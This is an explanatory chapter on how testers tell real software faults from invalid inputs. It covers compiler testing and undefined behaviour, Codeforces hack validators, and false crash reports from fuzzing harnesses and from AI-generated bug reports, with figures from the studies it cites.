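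With three or more compilers, testers can treat the majority output as correct. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output on a Csmith program, so the majority was a good guide in their work. This depends on the tests being valid, because if a program has undefined behaviour, two compilers may happen to produce the same output and a third a different one, though none of the three is wrong.

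### Shrinking a valid test can make it invalid

Csmith found bugs most effectively with programs averaging 81 kilobytes, far too long for a developer to read. Testers therefore use reducers, programs that repeatedly delete or simplify part of a test and keep the change if the compilers still disagree. Regehr, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs*, showed how this can destroy the evidence. Their example is a complete program that returns 3:

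```c
int main(void) {
    int x;
    x = 2;
    return x + 1;
}
```

Suppose a faulty compiler makes the program return the wrong value. The reducer tries deleting `x = 2`, and the compilers still disagree, so it keeps the shorter version. But that version reads `x`, which has not been set. GCC and Clang (LLVM's C compiler) returned different results for it on a common Linux platform even without optimisation, and neither compiler was wrong. The reducer then keeps shrinking an invalid test, which may no longer trigger the original bug.

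A reducer can also turn valid ordinary data into invalid input. When searching [10, 20, 30] for 30, `hasty` returns −1 and `leftmost` returns 2. A reducer that only requires the outputs to differ can delete elements until the array is empty, because `hasty` then still returns −1 and `leftmost` returns 0. The empty array breaks the precondition, so this difference doesn't show that either function is wrong. With a validator at each step, the reducer could stop at [30], a valid input that shows `hasty` is wrong.

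Regehr and colleagues built a reducer called C-Reduce that can run such a validator on every candidate. The script starts with quick checks, compiling the candidate and rejecting it if compilation fails or produces a reliable warning. It then passes the remaining candidates to KCC, an interpreter based on a formal description of C, or to Frama-C. An older reducer took a median of four minutes per test with Frama-C, and almost an hour with KCC.

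The checks are hard to avoid. *Isolating a Free-Range Miscompilation*, a post on Regehr's blog, describes reducing a failing test from GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers. The test needed 128 source files. With full checking, C-Reduce cut it to slightly under 4 kilobytes. Without checking, C-Reduce produced a test of about 1 kilobyte that wrote outside an array, which made it useless as a bug report. The post puts the chance of getting an invalid test this way at "roughly 100%". This is one expert's experience with one reducer, but he had been reducing compiler tests for years.

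Fewer than 1% of the reports that the makers of the Keil C compiler receive are real bugs, according to a web page for the compiler that Regehr and colleagues quote. The vendor doesn't break the figure down, so undefined behaviour may account for only some of the other reports.

A test program that crashes the compiler needs less checking for undefined behaviour, because developers will usually fix the crash even if the program reads an uninitialised variable. McKeeman's results include a compiler that took twenty minutes to translate `1 >> INT_MAX`. Executing that shift is undefined, but the slow translation is still a defect. In effect, the requirement that a compiler finish translating has a wider precondition than the requirement that the translated program print the right answer.

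### Counterexamples to an optimisation

One can also compare a function before and after optimisation, rather than comparing two compilers. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that does this for LLVM. The tool turns both versions into logical formulas and uses an automatic solver to search for an input on which the optimisation went wrong.

Alive2 tests whether an optimised function refines the original, which serves as the specification. If the original is well defined on an input, the optimised version must also be well defined on that input and return a result the original could have produced. Alive2 cannot simply look for different outputs because, as Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1*, compilers often change the meaning of code in ways the language rules allow.

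One of the bugs they found shows why the direction matters. The original code adds four signed 8-bit numbers in the order $((a+b)+c)+d$ and marks every addition as never overflowing. The optimiser rearranged this as $(a+c)+(b+d)$, to do two additions at once, and kept the no-overflow marking. A signed 8-bit number can be at most 127.

| $a, b, c, d$ | Original order | Rearranged order | Is the optimisation at fault? |
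|---|---|---|---|
| 100, −100, 100, −100 | Running sums 0, 100, 0 | $a+c$ is 200 and overflows | Yes |
| 100, 100, −100, −100 | $a+b$ is 200 and overflows | Both pairs sum to 0, total 0 | No |

The two versions behave differently in both rows, but only the first row is a counterexample. In the second, the original was already undefined, and the optimiser made it defined. The bug fix dropped the promise from the rearranged additions, so the sums in the first row now wrap to −56 and 56, which still add up to 0.

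Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own tests and found 121 refinement failures. Fifteen came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests designed to fail. The team reported 47 bugs, 28 of which had fixes by the time the paper appeared. The largest group, 43 failures, involved optimisations that went wrong when a value was undefined. Tests that use only ordinary numbers would never reach this case.

Alive2 also misses bugs, partly because it examines only a limited number of passes through each loop. It detected 29 of 36 known LLVM bugs that the team picked at random. A few of its early alarms depended on how the team read LLVM's rules. The team reported several optimisations of an instruction that rearranges vectors. The solver's results were correct under the team's reading, but after some discussion LLVM's developers settled on a different one.

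*Gauntlet* (2020) presents a less strict policy for testing compilers of P4, a language for programming network equipment. Its generator allows undefined behaviour in tests, and the tool records which outputs that behaviour can affect. If an optimisation changes one of those outputs, developers are warned that the change is suspicious but not necessarily wrong. This policy keeps information that Csmith's would exclude, but someone has to read the warnings.

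### Tests by language models and translation into Rust

Language models now help write compiler tests. *Bug Histories as Sources of Compiler Fuzzing Mutators* (2025) lists Fuzz4All, which uses a model to generate programs for testing compilers and similar systems, and YARPGen, a hand-built generator whose programs are free of undefined behaviour. *RVISmith* (2025) describes MetaMut, which uses a model to alter existing C and C++ programs.

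A model that writes C does not guarantee, as Csmith does, that its programs are free of undefined behaviour. It may leave a variable uninitialised or let a signed sum overflow, and the program will often compile and run anyway. This hardly matters for finding compiler crashes. But a separate tool has to check a model-written program before anyone uses it to show that a compiler produces wrong code, just as C-Reduce has to check each shortened test.

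Undefined behaviour also causes problems in testing translations from C to Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. Testers often run both versions on the same inputs and use the C program's output as the expected answer. That output is not a valid expected answer when the input triggers undefined behaviour in the C program.

A direct Rust translation of `exact` keeps the 32-bit positions and the midpoint formula. Rust defines what happens on overflow. By default, a debug build stops with an error, and a release build wraps the sum, which makes the midpoint negative. Using that midpoint as an array position then fails Rust's bounds check and stops the program. The translation therefore stops on the billion-element array in both builds, while one build of the C original may return the right position.

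Whether this counts against the translation depends on what the translator had to preserve. If the task was to match the C program wherever C defines its behaviour, the translation is correct, and the input shows only that the original has undefined behaviour. If the task was to search sorted arrays of any length, both programs are wrong. If the limit of 100,000 elements applies, the input is invalid and doesn't count against either program.

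### What the tools detect and miss

Sanitizers are compiler options that add checks that report violations as the program runs. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (UBSan) reports errors such as signed overflow and oversized shifts. AddressSanitizer (ASan) reports reads and writes outside an object, and MemorySanitizer (MSan) reports branches that depend on uninitialised memory. Sanitizers check only the current run, which suits a judge who already has the critic's input. UBSan would report the midpoint overflow in `exact` on the billion-element array even in a build that returned the right answer.

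A sanitizer run that reports nothing is weaker evidence than one that reports an error. When Regehr used UBSan and ASan while reducing the GMP test, the reducer kept introducing uninitialised storage and misused function pointers that neither sanitizer caught. *Isolating a Free-Range Miscompilation* concludes that the sanitizers are not completely reliable even with MSan added.

ASan can also miss a fault because the language rules allow what the program did. Contest programs often declare one global array of the maximum size and fill only the start of it. If `overrun` searches [10, 20, 30, 40] inside such an array, position 4 exists and holds 0. Reading it is well defined in C, so ASan reports nothing. But 0 is below 40, so `overrun` returns −1 on every build, and comparing outputs reveals the fault.

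Interpreters can check more, because they execute the program step by step and track the state of every piece of memory. For C, Regehr used tis-interpreter, and in his post he recommends that developers run their unit tests through it. If a test passes there and later breaks under a new compiler, the fault is very probably in the compiler. However, interpreters are slower, and tis-interpreter handled neither C++ nor assembly code.

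Miri does a similar job for Rust. Ordinary Rust code should never cause undefined behaviour, but code marked `unsafe` can, and translations from C often contain a lot of `unsafe` code. Miri detects out-of-bounds access, reads of uninitialised memory and many violations of Rust's rules for pointers. Programs run much more slowly under Miri than they do normally, and it cannot execute most calls into C libraries. Like the sanitizers, it checks only the inputs it is run on.

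A tool doesn't have to check for every undefined behaviour in the C standard. The second entry in CMU SEI's table of them, *CC. Undefined Behavior*, is a source file that doesn't end with a new line, and few judges would reject a program for that. According to Regehr and colleagues, Frama-C warns about a construct if a compiler developer would cite it as a reason not to fix a bug.

Compiling a program with several compilers and comparing the outputs is easier to set up than running it in an interpreter, and can show that the output depends on the build. Different outputs may come from undefined behaviour, unspecified behaviour, a compiler bug, or a program that reads the clock or runs several threads. Matching outputs don't rule out undefined behaviour, as the early Csmith programs showed.

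A judge can also specify a single compiler version, set of flags and machine as part of the task. This settles the implementation-defined choices and makes most results repeatable, but an undefined read may still depend on other things, such as where the system places the program in memory. Regehr and colleagues switched off Linux's randomisation of memory addresses for their experiments because some compiler bugs appeared only in some runs when it was on.

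Compiler flags can also change the language rules. With `-fwrapv`, GCC and Clang define signed overflow as wrapping, so they must keep the check in `add_bonus`, and the function works as intended. The flag does not fix `exact` on the billion-element array. The sum is now defined to wrap to a negative number, so the midpoint is negative and the program reads outside the array, which is still undefined.

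## Programming contests: hacks checked by validators

Since the early 2000s, online programming contests have let people submit witnesses against each other's programs, with points at stake. TopCoder has a challenge phase for this after the coding phase. Codeforces, which has run rounds since 2010, lets contestants attack each other's programs during the round, and the Universal Online Judge, a Chinese site, has a similar feature. Codeforces users call such an input a hack. The founder of Codeforces explains in its preliminary rules that he avoided TopCoder's word "challenge" because it translates badly into Russian and TopCoder might want it for itself.

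### One hack from start to finish

During a Codeforces round, the site runs each submission on only a few tests, called pretests. These usually leave out the largest inputs and the corner cases, so faulty programs can pass. A contestant whose program passes can lock it. They can then no longer resubmit, but they can read the programs of others in the same room, a random group of about 40 people.

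The detailed rules by MikeMirzayanov, the site's founder, encourage hackers to read their rivals' code. Contestants may not obfuscate their code, and hackers may not copy it by technical means, though they may retype it by hand and run it. One user asked whether he could download a rival's program, run it beside his own without reading it, and submit any input on which the outputs differed. Other users replied that he could not download it.

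Suppose the search task were a contest problem, with the array's length and the wanted value on the first line and the array on the second. A contestant reads `hasty`, notices the loop condition and submits this:

```
3 30
10 20 30
```

The judging system then works through five steps.

1. If the hacker sent a generator (a program that prints the input) instead of the input itself, the system runs it. A generator must print the same thing every time, so it may not take random numbers from the clock.
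2. The validator reads the input. If it rejects the input, the system tells the hacker and ignores the attempt, and `hasty` never runs.
3. The reference solution runs and returns 2.
4. `hasty` runs under the task's time and memory limits and returns −1.
5. The checker finds that −1 is wrong, so the hack succeeds. It would also succeed if `hasty` had crashed or run out of time.

MikeMirzayanov's rules give these scores:

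| Outcome | Hacker | Author of the program |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input, program fails | +100 points | Loses the points for this problem |
| Valid input, program passes | −50 points | No change |
| Invalid input | No change | No change |
| Someone has already hacked the program, or its author has replaced it | No change | No change |

After a successful hack, the input joins the tests that the hacked solution's author must pass on the next attempt, but an author who has locked the problem cannot resubmit. Hacks earn no points in Divisions 3 and 4, the rounds for weaker contestants, according to a reply to *Can someone explain how hacking in codefores work*, a question on the site.

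If a hacker thinks that a valid input will break the program with probability $p$, the expected gain is $100p - 50(1-p)$, which is positive when $p$ is above one third. The penalty discourages guessing, and one early commenter on the rules wanted it to stop floods of brute-force hacks. But it doesn't discourage invalid inputs. If the validator accepts the input with probability $q$, the expected gain is $q\,(150p - 50)$, where $p$ is now the chance of success given that the input is accepted. A lower $q$ shrinks the gain but never turns it into a loss, so a hacker who is unsure whether an input is valid may as well submit it.

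Contests also judge a program only by how one build of it behaves on one machine. In the discussion under the preliminary rules, a user described a failed hack against a program that contained uninitialised variables. He asked how to break such programs "surely" and not by chance, and another user replied that ordinary rounds offered no good way. He lost 50 points for the failed hack, even though the program was defective under the language standard if his input made it read one of those variables.

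### A validator for the search task

Codeforces requires a validator for every problem, according to a tutorial by the user I_love_Hoang_Yen on testlib, the C++ library in which most Codeforces setters write them. Here is one for the search task:

```cpp
#include <vector>
#include "testlib.h"

int main(int argc, char** argv) {
    // tell testlib that this program is a validator
    registerValidation(argc, argv);

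    int n = inf.readInt(1, 100000, "n");
    inf.readSpace();
    int v = inf.readInt(-1000000000, 1000000000, "v");
    inf.readEoln();
    std::vector<int> a = inf.readInts(n, -1000000000, 1000000000, "a");
    inf.readEoln();
    inf.readEof();

    bool found = false;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        if (i > 0)
            ensuref(a[i-1] <= a[i], "a is not sorted at position %d", i);
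        if (a[i] == v) found = true;
    }
    ensuref(found, "v does not occur in a");
}
```

`inf` is the input file. Each `read` call reads the next piece of it and stops the validator with an error if that piece is not what the call requires. The first call reads an integer from 1 to 100,000, the second exactly one space, and the third the value to find. `readEoln` requires the line to end there. `readInts` reads `n` integers with single spaces between them, and `readEof` requires the file to end after the second line. The loop then checks that the array is in order and contains the value. For [30, 20, 40] it stops at position 1, because 30 is greater than 20.

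The task doesn't specify how large the integers may be, but this validator needs a limit. I chose a billion only because it fits in an `int`.

 The setter must add the same limit to the statement, since contestants see the statement and not the validator.

Strict checking of spaces protects programs whose algorithm is right. If a hack put two spaces between 10 and 20, a C++ program that reads numbers with `cin` would skip both. A Python program that splits the line at every space would get an empty string between the numbers and crash when converting it to an integer. The outputs would differ, but the Python program's author was entitled to rely on the layout given in the problem statement. The end-of-file check similarly protects a program that reads numbers until the file ends, which would treat any extra number as part of the array.

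Judges tend to check output less strictly than input. By default, the contest platform Kattis ignores differences in spacing and capitalization when it compares a program's output with the answer. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) also uses Kattis's format for packaging problems.

Strict format rules can make a hack fail even when the target program is faulty. Adibov, a Codeforces user, wrote a generator for a hack and received only the message that the validator expected the end of a line. Another user explained that a stray space at the end of a line is enough to cause this error. Adibov lost no points, but he believed he had missed two successful hacks.

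### Testing the validator

A validator can itself have bugs, so a Kattis package may include a directory, `invalid_inputs`, of files that at least one of the problem's validators must reject. The example in the documentation is a task that takes an integer from −32,768 to 32,766 and adds 1. Its invalid files contain 32767 (one too large), the word "zero", and two numbers on one line.

These invalid files can reveal false acceptances but not false rejections. For example, the documentation's sample Python validator ends by checking `sys.readline`, which does not exist, so the script crashes on every input. Kattis treats only exit code 42 as acceptance, so the script correctly rejects all three invalid files but also rejects every valid one. A setter would notice quickly, because the validators must also accept the problem's real test data.

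Repairing that line still leaves two faults in the script. It requires the number to be less than 32,766, so it wrongly rejects 32,766 itself. It also compares the line with a pattern meant to exclude leading zeros but never uses the result, so it accepts 007. The script handles the sample input and the three invalid files correctly, so they reveal neither fault. Finding both requires a valid test with 32,766 and an invalid file with a leading zero.

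A package can have several validators, and an input must pass all of them. If two validators accept the sets $V_1$ and $V_2$, the package accepts $V_1 \cap V_2$. An invalid input gets through only if both validators miss it, but a valid one fails if either validator rejects it. Adding validators therefore helps protect correct programs from invalid hacks, but makes it more likely that a valid hack is rejected.

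Codeforces setters prepare problems in Polygon, a system that handled more than 50,000 problems in 2023. MikeMirzayanov describes two automatic warnings he added to it. The first appears when no test reaches the lowest or highest value that the validator allows for a variable. The second appears when a limit in the validator differs from the limit in the statement. He built the second warning after such a mismatch affected a few contestants in a round, and it works only for simple constant limits.

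After a warning or a rejection, someone still has to decide what is wrong. Eolymp's *Validators*, the documentation of another contest site, tells setters to run a new validator on the existing tests before saving it, see which tests it rejects, and decide whether the validator or the test is wrong.

### When the judge's tools fail

In April 2024, the standings of Codeforces Round 938 showed the solutions to problem G as hacked, even those of the site's strongest competitors. The problem asks for the best path through a grid of numbers, and one input file can hold many grids. The statement limited the total number of cells in a file to 200,000, but the validator did not check this limit. One of the hacks contained 999 grids of 100 by 100 cells, about fifty times the limit. Programs that were fast enough for every valid file ran out of time on it.

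The users were right to blame the validator. mainyutin (2024), one of the organisers, announced that they had fixed the validation of hacks for problem G and would rejudge all the successful hacks. The pretests were unaffected. The validator had failed to check a total over many grids, which Polygon's comparison of simple limits does not cover.

A simpler case occurred in another round, where the problem statement guaranteed that $n$ would be at least 2 but the validator accepted 1. A hack with $n = 1$ broke programs that did not have to handle that value, until the organisers corrected the validator.

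Validators can also enforce a rule that contestants have never seen. StarSilk found that the validator for problem 2089E rejected any input in which the values of $n$ added up to more than 80, although the problem statement contained no such limit. A setter apologised and added it to the statement. The validator had been rejecting inputs that were valid under the original statement, and the setters made it correct by narrowing the task. Meyer's rule against hidden clauses forbids such unstated limits. Before the correction, anyone looking for an algorithm that could handle larger totals was working on a harder problem than the setters intended.

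Official test data can be invalid too. The testlib tutorial cites the 2007 ICPC World Finals as proof that experienced setters make this mistake. In *Problem F*, a message to the coaches, the contest's director admits that a defect in the test data for one problem of the 2000 finals had escaped every check (Poucher, 2000). Two judges had solved the problem in three languages, and their programs ran correctly on the contest machines. A third judge had looked through the data during the contest.

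Poucher doesn't state the defect, but he implies that the data violated a guarantee that every point in a network could be reached from every other. He remarks that the winning team had solved the problem in the most general way, without using that guarantee, because doing so took only about a minute longer. The judges' programs presumably didn't rely on it either, which would explain why they agreed with each other and didn't expose the defect. Reference solutions can agree on an answer even when the input is invalid.

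The organisers repaired the data and judged the problem again. For the top ten places, they gave each team the better of its ranks in the old and new standings. This did not compensate teams for any time they had spent looking for bugs in correct programs.

Invalid tests do not always change verdicts. The University of Waterloo withdrew five inputs from one of its contests because they did not meet the specification, then retested every submission without them. No verdict changed, because each program that had failed on a withdrawn input also failed in the same way on a valid one.

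A hack can also make the judge's own programs fail. Another Codeforces user, jackylova_fan_fan_fan, attacked a solution with an input of 200,000 numbers and received the verdict "Unexpected verdict". Other users explained that a solution by one of the problem's authors or testers, which was supposed to pass, had failed on the input. A much smaller input ran normally, so one guess was that the official solution had been too slow. These explanations come from users, not the site, but they fit the procedure. If the reference solution fails at step 3, the judge has no trusted answer to compare with the candidate's, so the input is primarily evidence about the reference solution.

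### A million hacks

*Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) collects the records of 1,002,339 hacking attempts from 1,647 Codeforces contests. The validator rejected 15.4% of them, or about 154,000. Without it, each of those inputs would have run against somebody's program. The records don't show how many would have made a correct program fail, or how many were slips like Adibov's. An invalid hack carries no penalty, which may raise the share by giving hackers less reason to check their inputs first.

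Hort and Moonen report that 42.1% of attempts succeeded and 39.2% failed, but their count of 393,382 successes is 39.2% of the total. Whichever figure is right, about half of the hacks that reached a program broke it. That is well above the one-third success rate at which hacking starts to raise a contestant's expected score, so contestants were attacking selectively. Most successful hacks made the program give a wrong answer, and about a fifth made it exceed its time limit.

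The published dataset is smaller, with 288,617 successful hacks for 5,578 problems. Codeforces shortens long inputs in its public records, so Hort and Moonen had to drop 104,765 hacks that could not be replayed. Hacks against slow programs often need the longest input the task allows, so the dataset probably contains too few of them. It also leaves out the 154,000 real attempts that validators rejected, which would be useful for testing other validators. It includes source code for only 2,196 of the hacked programs.

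Contests are useful evidence about validators because people on both sides care about the result. Hackers look for any input that will earn points, and contestants whose programs are hacked complain when an input breaks the rules. The faults in Round 938 were noticed because they harmed many people at once, including famous ones. A validator that wrongly made one contestant lose a problem might never attract attention, so the known incidents are weak evidence of how often validators are wrong.

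The procedure also depends on what setters do before anyone writes a candidate program. They set a limit for every number, specify the exact layout of the input file, including newlines, and write a solution they trust. Most software has no such limits, exact format or trusted solution. The developers of a spreadsheet program or web framework rarely state the longest text it must handle or which combinations of settings it must support, and someone who finds an input that breaks the software has no validator to check whether that input is allowed.

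## Software without a written precondition: false alarms in the field

Most functions in ordinary software rely on conditions that nobody wrote down. A function may need a non-empty list, or it may work only after another function has run. Programmers who call it usually meet these conditions because they wrote the function themselves or copied a call that worked. An automatic tester that has only the function's name and argument types will often violate them, and the resulting crash may come from the invalid call rather than a bug in the function.

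Such crashes are common in fuzzing, a testing method that runs a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs and checks for failures. A fuzzer produces strings of bytes, so testing a single function requires a harness (also called a fuzz driver), a small program that turns the bytes into arguments and calls the function.

Amusuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseCrashReducer*, give an example from LibRaw, a library for reading camera image files. The function `crxDecodePlane` takes the address of an image record and the number of one plane of the image. Simplified, it works like this:

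```c
void decode_plane(void *p, unsigned plane) {
    Image *img = p;
    for (int i = 0; i < img->rows * img->cols; i++)
        read_offsets(&img->tiles[i].comps[plane]);
}
```

The type `void *` means "the address of anything", so the compiler accepts any buffer. The harness passes up to 2,048 random bytes and a plane number from 0 to 3. If there are too few bytes to fill an image record, the function reads past the end of the buffer. If there are enough, the function treats some of them as the address of the tiles and tries to read memory there.

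LibRaw's own code prepares the record before calling the function. According to Amusuo and colleagues' system, `crxLoadRaw` has to initialise the record, `crxSetupImageData` has to run before the call, and the plane number must be less than the number of planes in the image. None of these conditions appears in the function's signature. If every real caller meets them, the crash shows only that the harness is wrong. Under Meyer's contract rule, the harness is the client that failed to meet its obligations, but here the contract is implied only by how the rest of the library calls the function.

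### Recovering the missing precondition

If programmers do write preconditions, a testing tool can use them to separate real bugs from invalid tests. The Java Modeling Language (JML) lets programmers state conditions in comments beside a Java method, and testing tools turn those comments into checks. If a test passes a bad argument to the method under test, the tool discards the test as meaningless. If the test's call is valid but the method then passes a bad argument to a second method, the method under test has a bug.

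Few programs have such comments, so researchers tried to infer the conditions. *Eclat* (Pacheco, 2005) describes a tool of the same name for Java, which Pacheco developed with Michael Ernst. The tool records what was always true of a program's inputs and results during runs that its users consider correct, such as a passing test suite. It then generates new inputs and labels each one according to which of these conditions it breaks.

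| Inferred condition on the input | Inferred condition on the result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | Normal |
| Holds | Broken | Possible fault |
| Broken | Broken | Illegal input |
| Broken | Holds | Normal, but new |

Suppose the test suite for `leftmost` contains only sorted arrays. Eclat could infer that the array must be sorted and that the returned position holds the value. The unsorted array [30, 20, 40] breaks both conditions, so Eclat would correctly label it illegal. But if no array in the suite contained a repeated value, Eclat could infer that each element must be strictly greater than the one before. It would then attribute a real failure on [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] to an illegal input.

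In later experiments, some of the inferred preconditions were too strict, so classifying inputs by them missed faults that a tester could find just by looking for uncaught exceptions. The method still saved people a lot of work. According to Pacheco, the inputs that Eclat selected for inspection were about ten times as likely to reveal a fault as those in the full set it generated.

Symbolic execution is another way to find failures. It treats a program's input as unknown, follows each possible path through the code, and uses a solver to find values that lead to a crash. Wallace's *Symbolic Execution*, a 2010 university lecture, lists "zero false positives" among its advantages. That claim is reasonable if the tool starts at the program's entry point, because the solver's values are then a real input that crashes the program. But the number of paths grows so quickly that these tools often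 fail to reach code deep inside a large program.

*Under-Constrained Symbolic Execution* (Ramos and Engler, 2015) describes UC-KLEE, a tool that can start at any function in a program. It reaches deep code immediately but skips the earlier code that would have ensured the function received proper arguments. One false alarm came from BIND, a widely used server for internet domain names. BIND stores a block of data as a buffer and a length, and one of its functions compares two blocks up to the shorter of their lengths. UC-KLEE had no precondition requiring the length to match the buffer, so it tried lengths greater than the buffer's size and reported that the comparison read past the end. Adding a one-line precondition removed 623 error reports, about 7.5% of BIND's total.

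Ramos and Engler also used a second program to compensate for missing preconditions. They ran the versions of a function from before and after a patch on the same unknown input, and looked for cases where only the patched version crashed. Both versions usually have the same unwritten preconditions, so an input that breaks them usually crashes both. A null pointer, for example, will crash both if neither checks for it.

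The comparison still produced thousands of false alarms in BIND and in OpenSSL, a library for encrypted connections:

| | BIND | OpenSSL |
|---|---|---|
| Patches checked | 487 | 324 |
| Reports of crashes only in the patched version | 2,446 | 1,423 |
| Left after adding preconditions by hand | 1,419 | 1,286 |
| Left after the "belief" filter | 35 | 25 |
| Reports of real bugs | 3 | 5 |

Before filtering, only about one report in 800 for BIND described a real bug, even though every report came with an input on which two versions behaved differently. The belief filter removed most of the false reports by keeping an error only if it would occur for every input consistent with the checks the function and its callers had already made. For example, if a function dereferences a pointer it has just found to be null, the code is inconsistent whatever the precondition was meant to be.

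Ramos and Engler wrote about 400 lines of preconditions for BIND, which has about 400,000 lines of code. They added preconditions only in response to false alarms. Writing a full specification would have taken far longer.

Ramos and Engler examined some of the crashes that occurred in both the old and patched versions and found five previously unknown bugs, including an OpenSSL vulnerability that was nearly six years old. Discarding every shared crash would have hidden these bugs. The old version was useful for deciding whether the patch had introduced a crash, but it could not be assumed to be correct.

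### Harnesses written by language models

Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects. By May 2025, it had helped developers find and fix about 50,000 bugs. People wrote most of the harnesses, and many functions still go untested. OSS-Fuzz-Gen, a related Google project, uses language models to write harnesses for functions that existing harnesses rarely reach. These functions often handle data that other code has already checked, so a harness that calls them directly is likely to produce false crashes.

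Amusuo and colleagues tested OSS-Fuzz-Gen with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1,555 functions from 336 projects in summer 2025. The standard system produced 5,080 crashes and marked about 70% of them as false. They then tried two ways to reduce the number of false crashes.

The first approach was to work out the precondition before writing the harness. An agent read the function and the code that called it, then listed conditions such as the required size of a buffer or the functions that must run first. With this list, the share of harnesses that met every listed condition rose from 39% to 63%, according to a model that graded them. But the number of crashes fell by only 4.8%, to 4,835. In a sample of 20 remaining crashes, 12 occurred in other functions that the harness called and four occurred further down the chain of calls. The agent had not listed conditions for these functions, which may explain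 why the number of crashes fell so little.

The second method examined each crash afterwards. Amusuo and colleagues call a crash feasible if someone can trigger it through one of the program's external entry points. Their second agent traced the calls that led to the crashing function and looked for checks that would block the bad input. In one case, a harness gave a single byte to `GetRoot`, a function in the FlexBuffers data format library that reads the last two bytes of a buffer without checking its length. The agent classified the crash as infeasible because the command-line program `flatc` first calls a verification function that requires at least three bytes. The conclusion is sound for `flatc`, but another program using the library might call `GetRoot` without verifying the buffer first.

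The agent rejected about 61% of the 2,785 crashes that the earlier stage had attributed to the program. That figure is not a reliable estimate of how many were false alarms. The researchers reviewed 20 of the agent's analyses and considered only ten reliable, and four of those ten concerned real bugs. They also ran the agent three times on each of 200 crashes, and it reached the same conclusion every time for only 68% of them.

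Some of these verdicts changed because the preconditions were unwritten and could not be determined from the code. In one case, users could set a variable to zero, and one run of the agent treated that as possible while another assumed that no user would do it. In another, three public functions could trigger the crash, but the project itself always called them correctly. Reading the project's code more carefully may not resolve either dispute, because the developers still have to decide which uses they support.

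*FuzzAgent* (2026) describes a system that writes harnesses for libraries and investigates the crashes. It reports that 20% of the system's claimed bugs were false, compared with 94% to nearly 100% for three earlier tools. Of the 128 claimed bugs, the system's developers rejected 20 when they tried to reproduce them and excluded another six after hearing from the libraries' maintainers. Maintainers have acknowledged or fixed 90 of the remaining 102.

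In 12 of the 20 cases that the developers rejected, the system had not found the rule for valid use in the library's documentation. In the other eight, it had the relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. When the developers gave these 20 cases to a different model, GLM-5.2, it correctly attributed 14 of them to the harness. Since all 20 were false alarms, this test does not measure how often GLM-5.2 would dismiss a real bug.

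### Property-based testing of Python packages

A program can also behave incorrectly without crashing. In property-based testing, the tester states a rule that should hold for a class of inputs, and a library generates inputs to look for violations. For example, encoding a value and then decoding it should return the original. The tester therefore has to decide both which inputs the function accepts and what should be true of the result.

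Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, gave this job to an agent running Claude Opus 4.1. The agent read the code and documentation of 100 Python packages, proposed rules, tested them with the Hypothesis library, and investigated failures before writing a bug report. The researchers instructed it to test only what the code was claimed to do, and to reject extreme inputs that violated implicit preconditions. If all callers checked their input first, a failure on unchecked input counted as a false alarm. They also instructed the agent to prefer tests that missed some valid inputs to tests that included invalid ones. In the terms used earlier for validators, this meant accepting more false rejections to reduce false acceptances.

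The agent wrote 984 reports. Two of the researchers independently reviewed 50 of them and then discussed their disagreements. They judged 56% to be valid bugs (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%) and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting. The share of valid bugs among all 984 is probably lower, because the sample excluded the fifth of reports that a model had scored worst. The reviewers' agreement score was at first only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so even people who could study the code had trouble deciding what counted as a bug.

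Stricter selection lowered the share of false alarms. Of the 21 reports that received full marks under a later scoring scheme, 18 were valid. One report that led to a fix concerned `numpy.random.wald`, a NumPy function that draws random numbers from a distribution with only positive values. With a mean of 100 million, it sometimes returned negative numbers because of lost precision. That mean is extreme, but the documentation requires only that it be greater than 0, so the input was valid and the developers accepted a patch.

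Maaz and colleagues do not break down why the other reports were invalid, but they identify one general cause, which is that the agent could not distinguish intentional design choices from mistakes. For example, the `requests` package contains a class, `LookupDict`, based on Python's dictionary type. The agent reported a bug because the class did not behave like a dictionary. Someone had made the same complaint in 2022, and a maintainer had replied that the class was never meant to work that way.

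Another report concerned a `dateutil` function that calculates the date of Easter. The agent assumed that the result must be a Sunday. For the year 2480, the function's Julian calendar option returned 19 April, which is a Friday in Python's date library. But the library uses the modern Gregorian calendar, in which that Julian date is 5 May, a Sunday. The maintainers said the behaviour was intended but admitted it was confusing. The input was valid, and the mistake was in the rule for judging the output.

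### What happened at curl

Each false alarm takes up a developer's time. Google says in a post about OSS-Fuzz that scanners relying purely on AI agents often produce many false positives, which developers then have to investigate and try to reproduce. The maintainers of curl, a program and library for transferring data over networks, have been unusually open about the time they lose this way.

curl used to pay rewards for vulnerability reports. Early in 2026, it received seven reports in sixteen hours. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, said that some described real bugs and took a good while to deal with, but none described a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. These reports were wrong about security even when they were right that the code had a fault. An input can therefore be valid evidence for one claim and no evidence for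 a stronger one.

Stenberg tried to discourage careless reports before ending the rewards. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, he added a form asking whether the reporter had used AI, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. He banned some reporters, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. curl ended the rewards in January 2026. Its notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, said the rewards gave people too strong an incentive to find and "make up" problems.

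Reports from a more capable model were easier to handle because there were few of them, but they still needed checking. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg describes an analysis of curl by Mythos, a model from Anthropic. The analysis listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity, and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives about shortcomings that curl's documentation already described. The relevant conditions were written down, so the problem was in applying them. Five findings are too few to estimate an error rate.

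### When an attacker chooses the input

An unwritten precondition does not excuse every failure on bad data. If an attacker controls the input, a program that reads out of bounds on malformed data has a security defect, because the attacker has no reason to respect the precondition. Wallace states that code that faces attackers must guard against all possible inputs.

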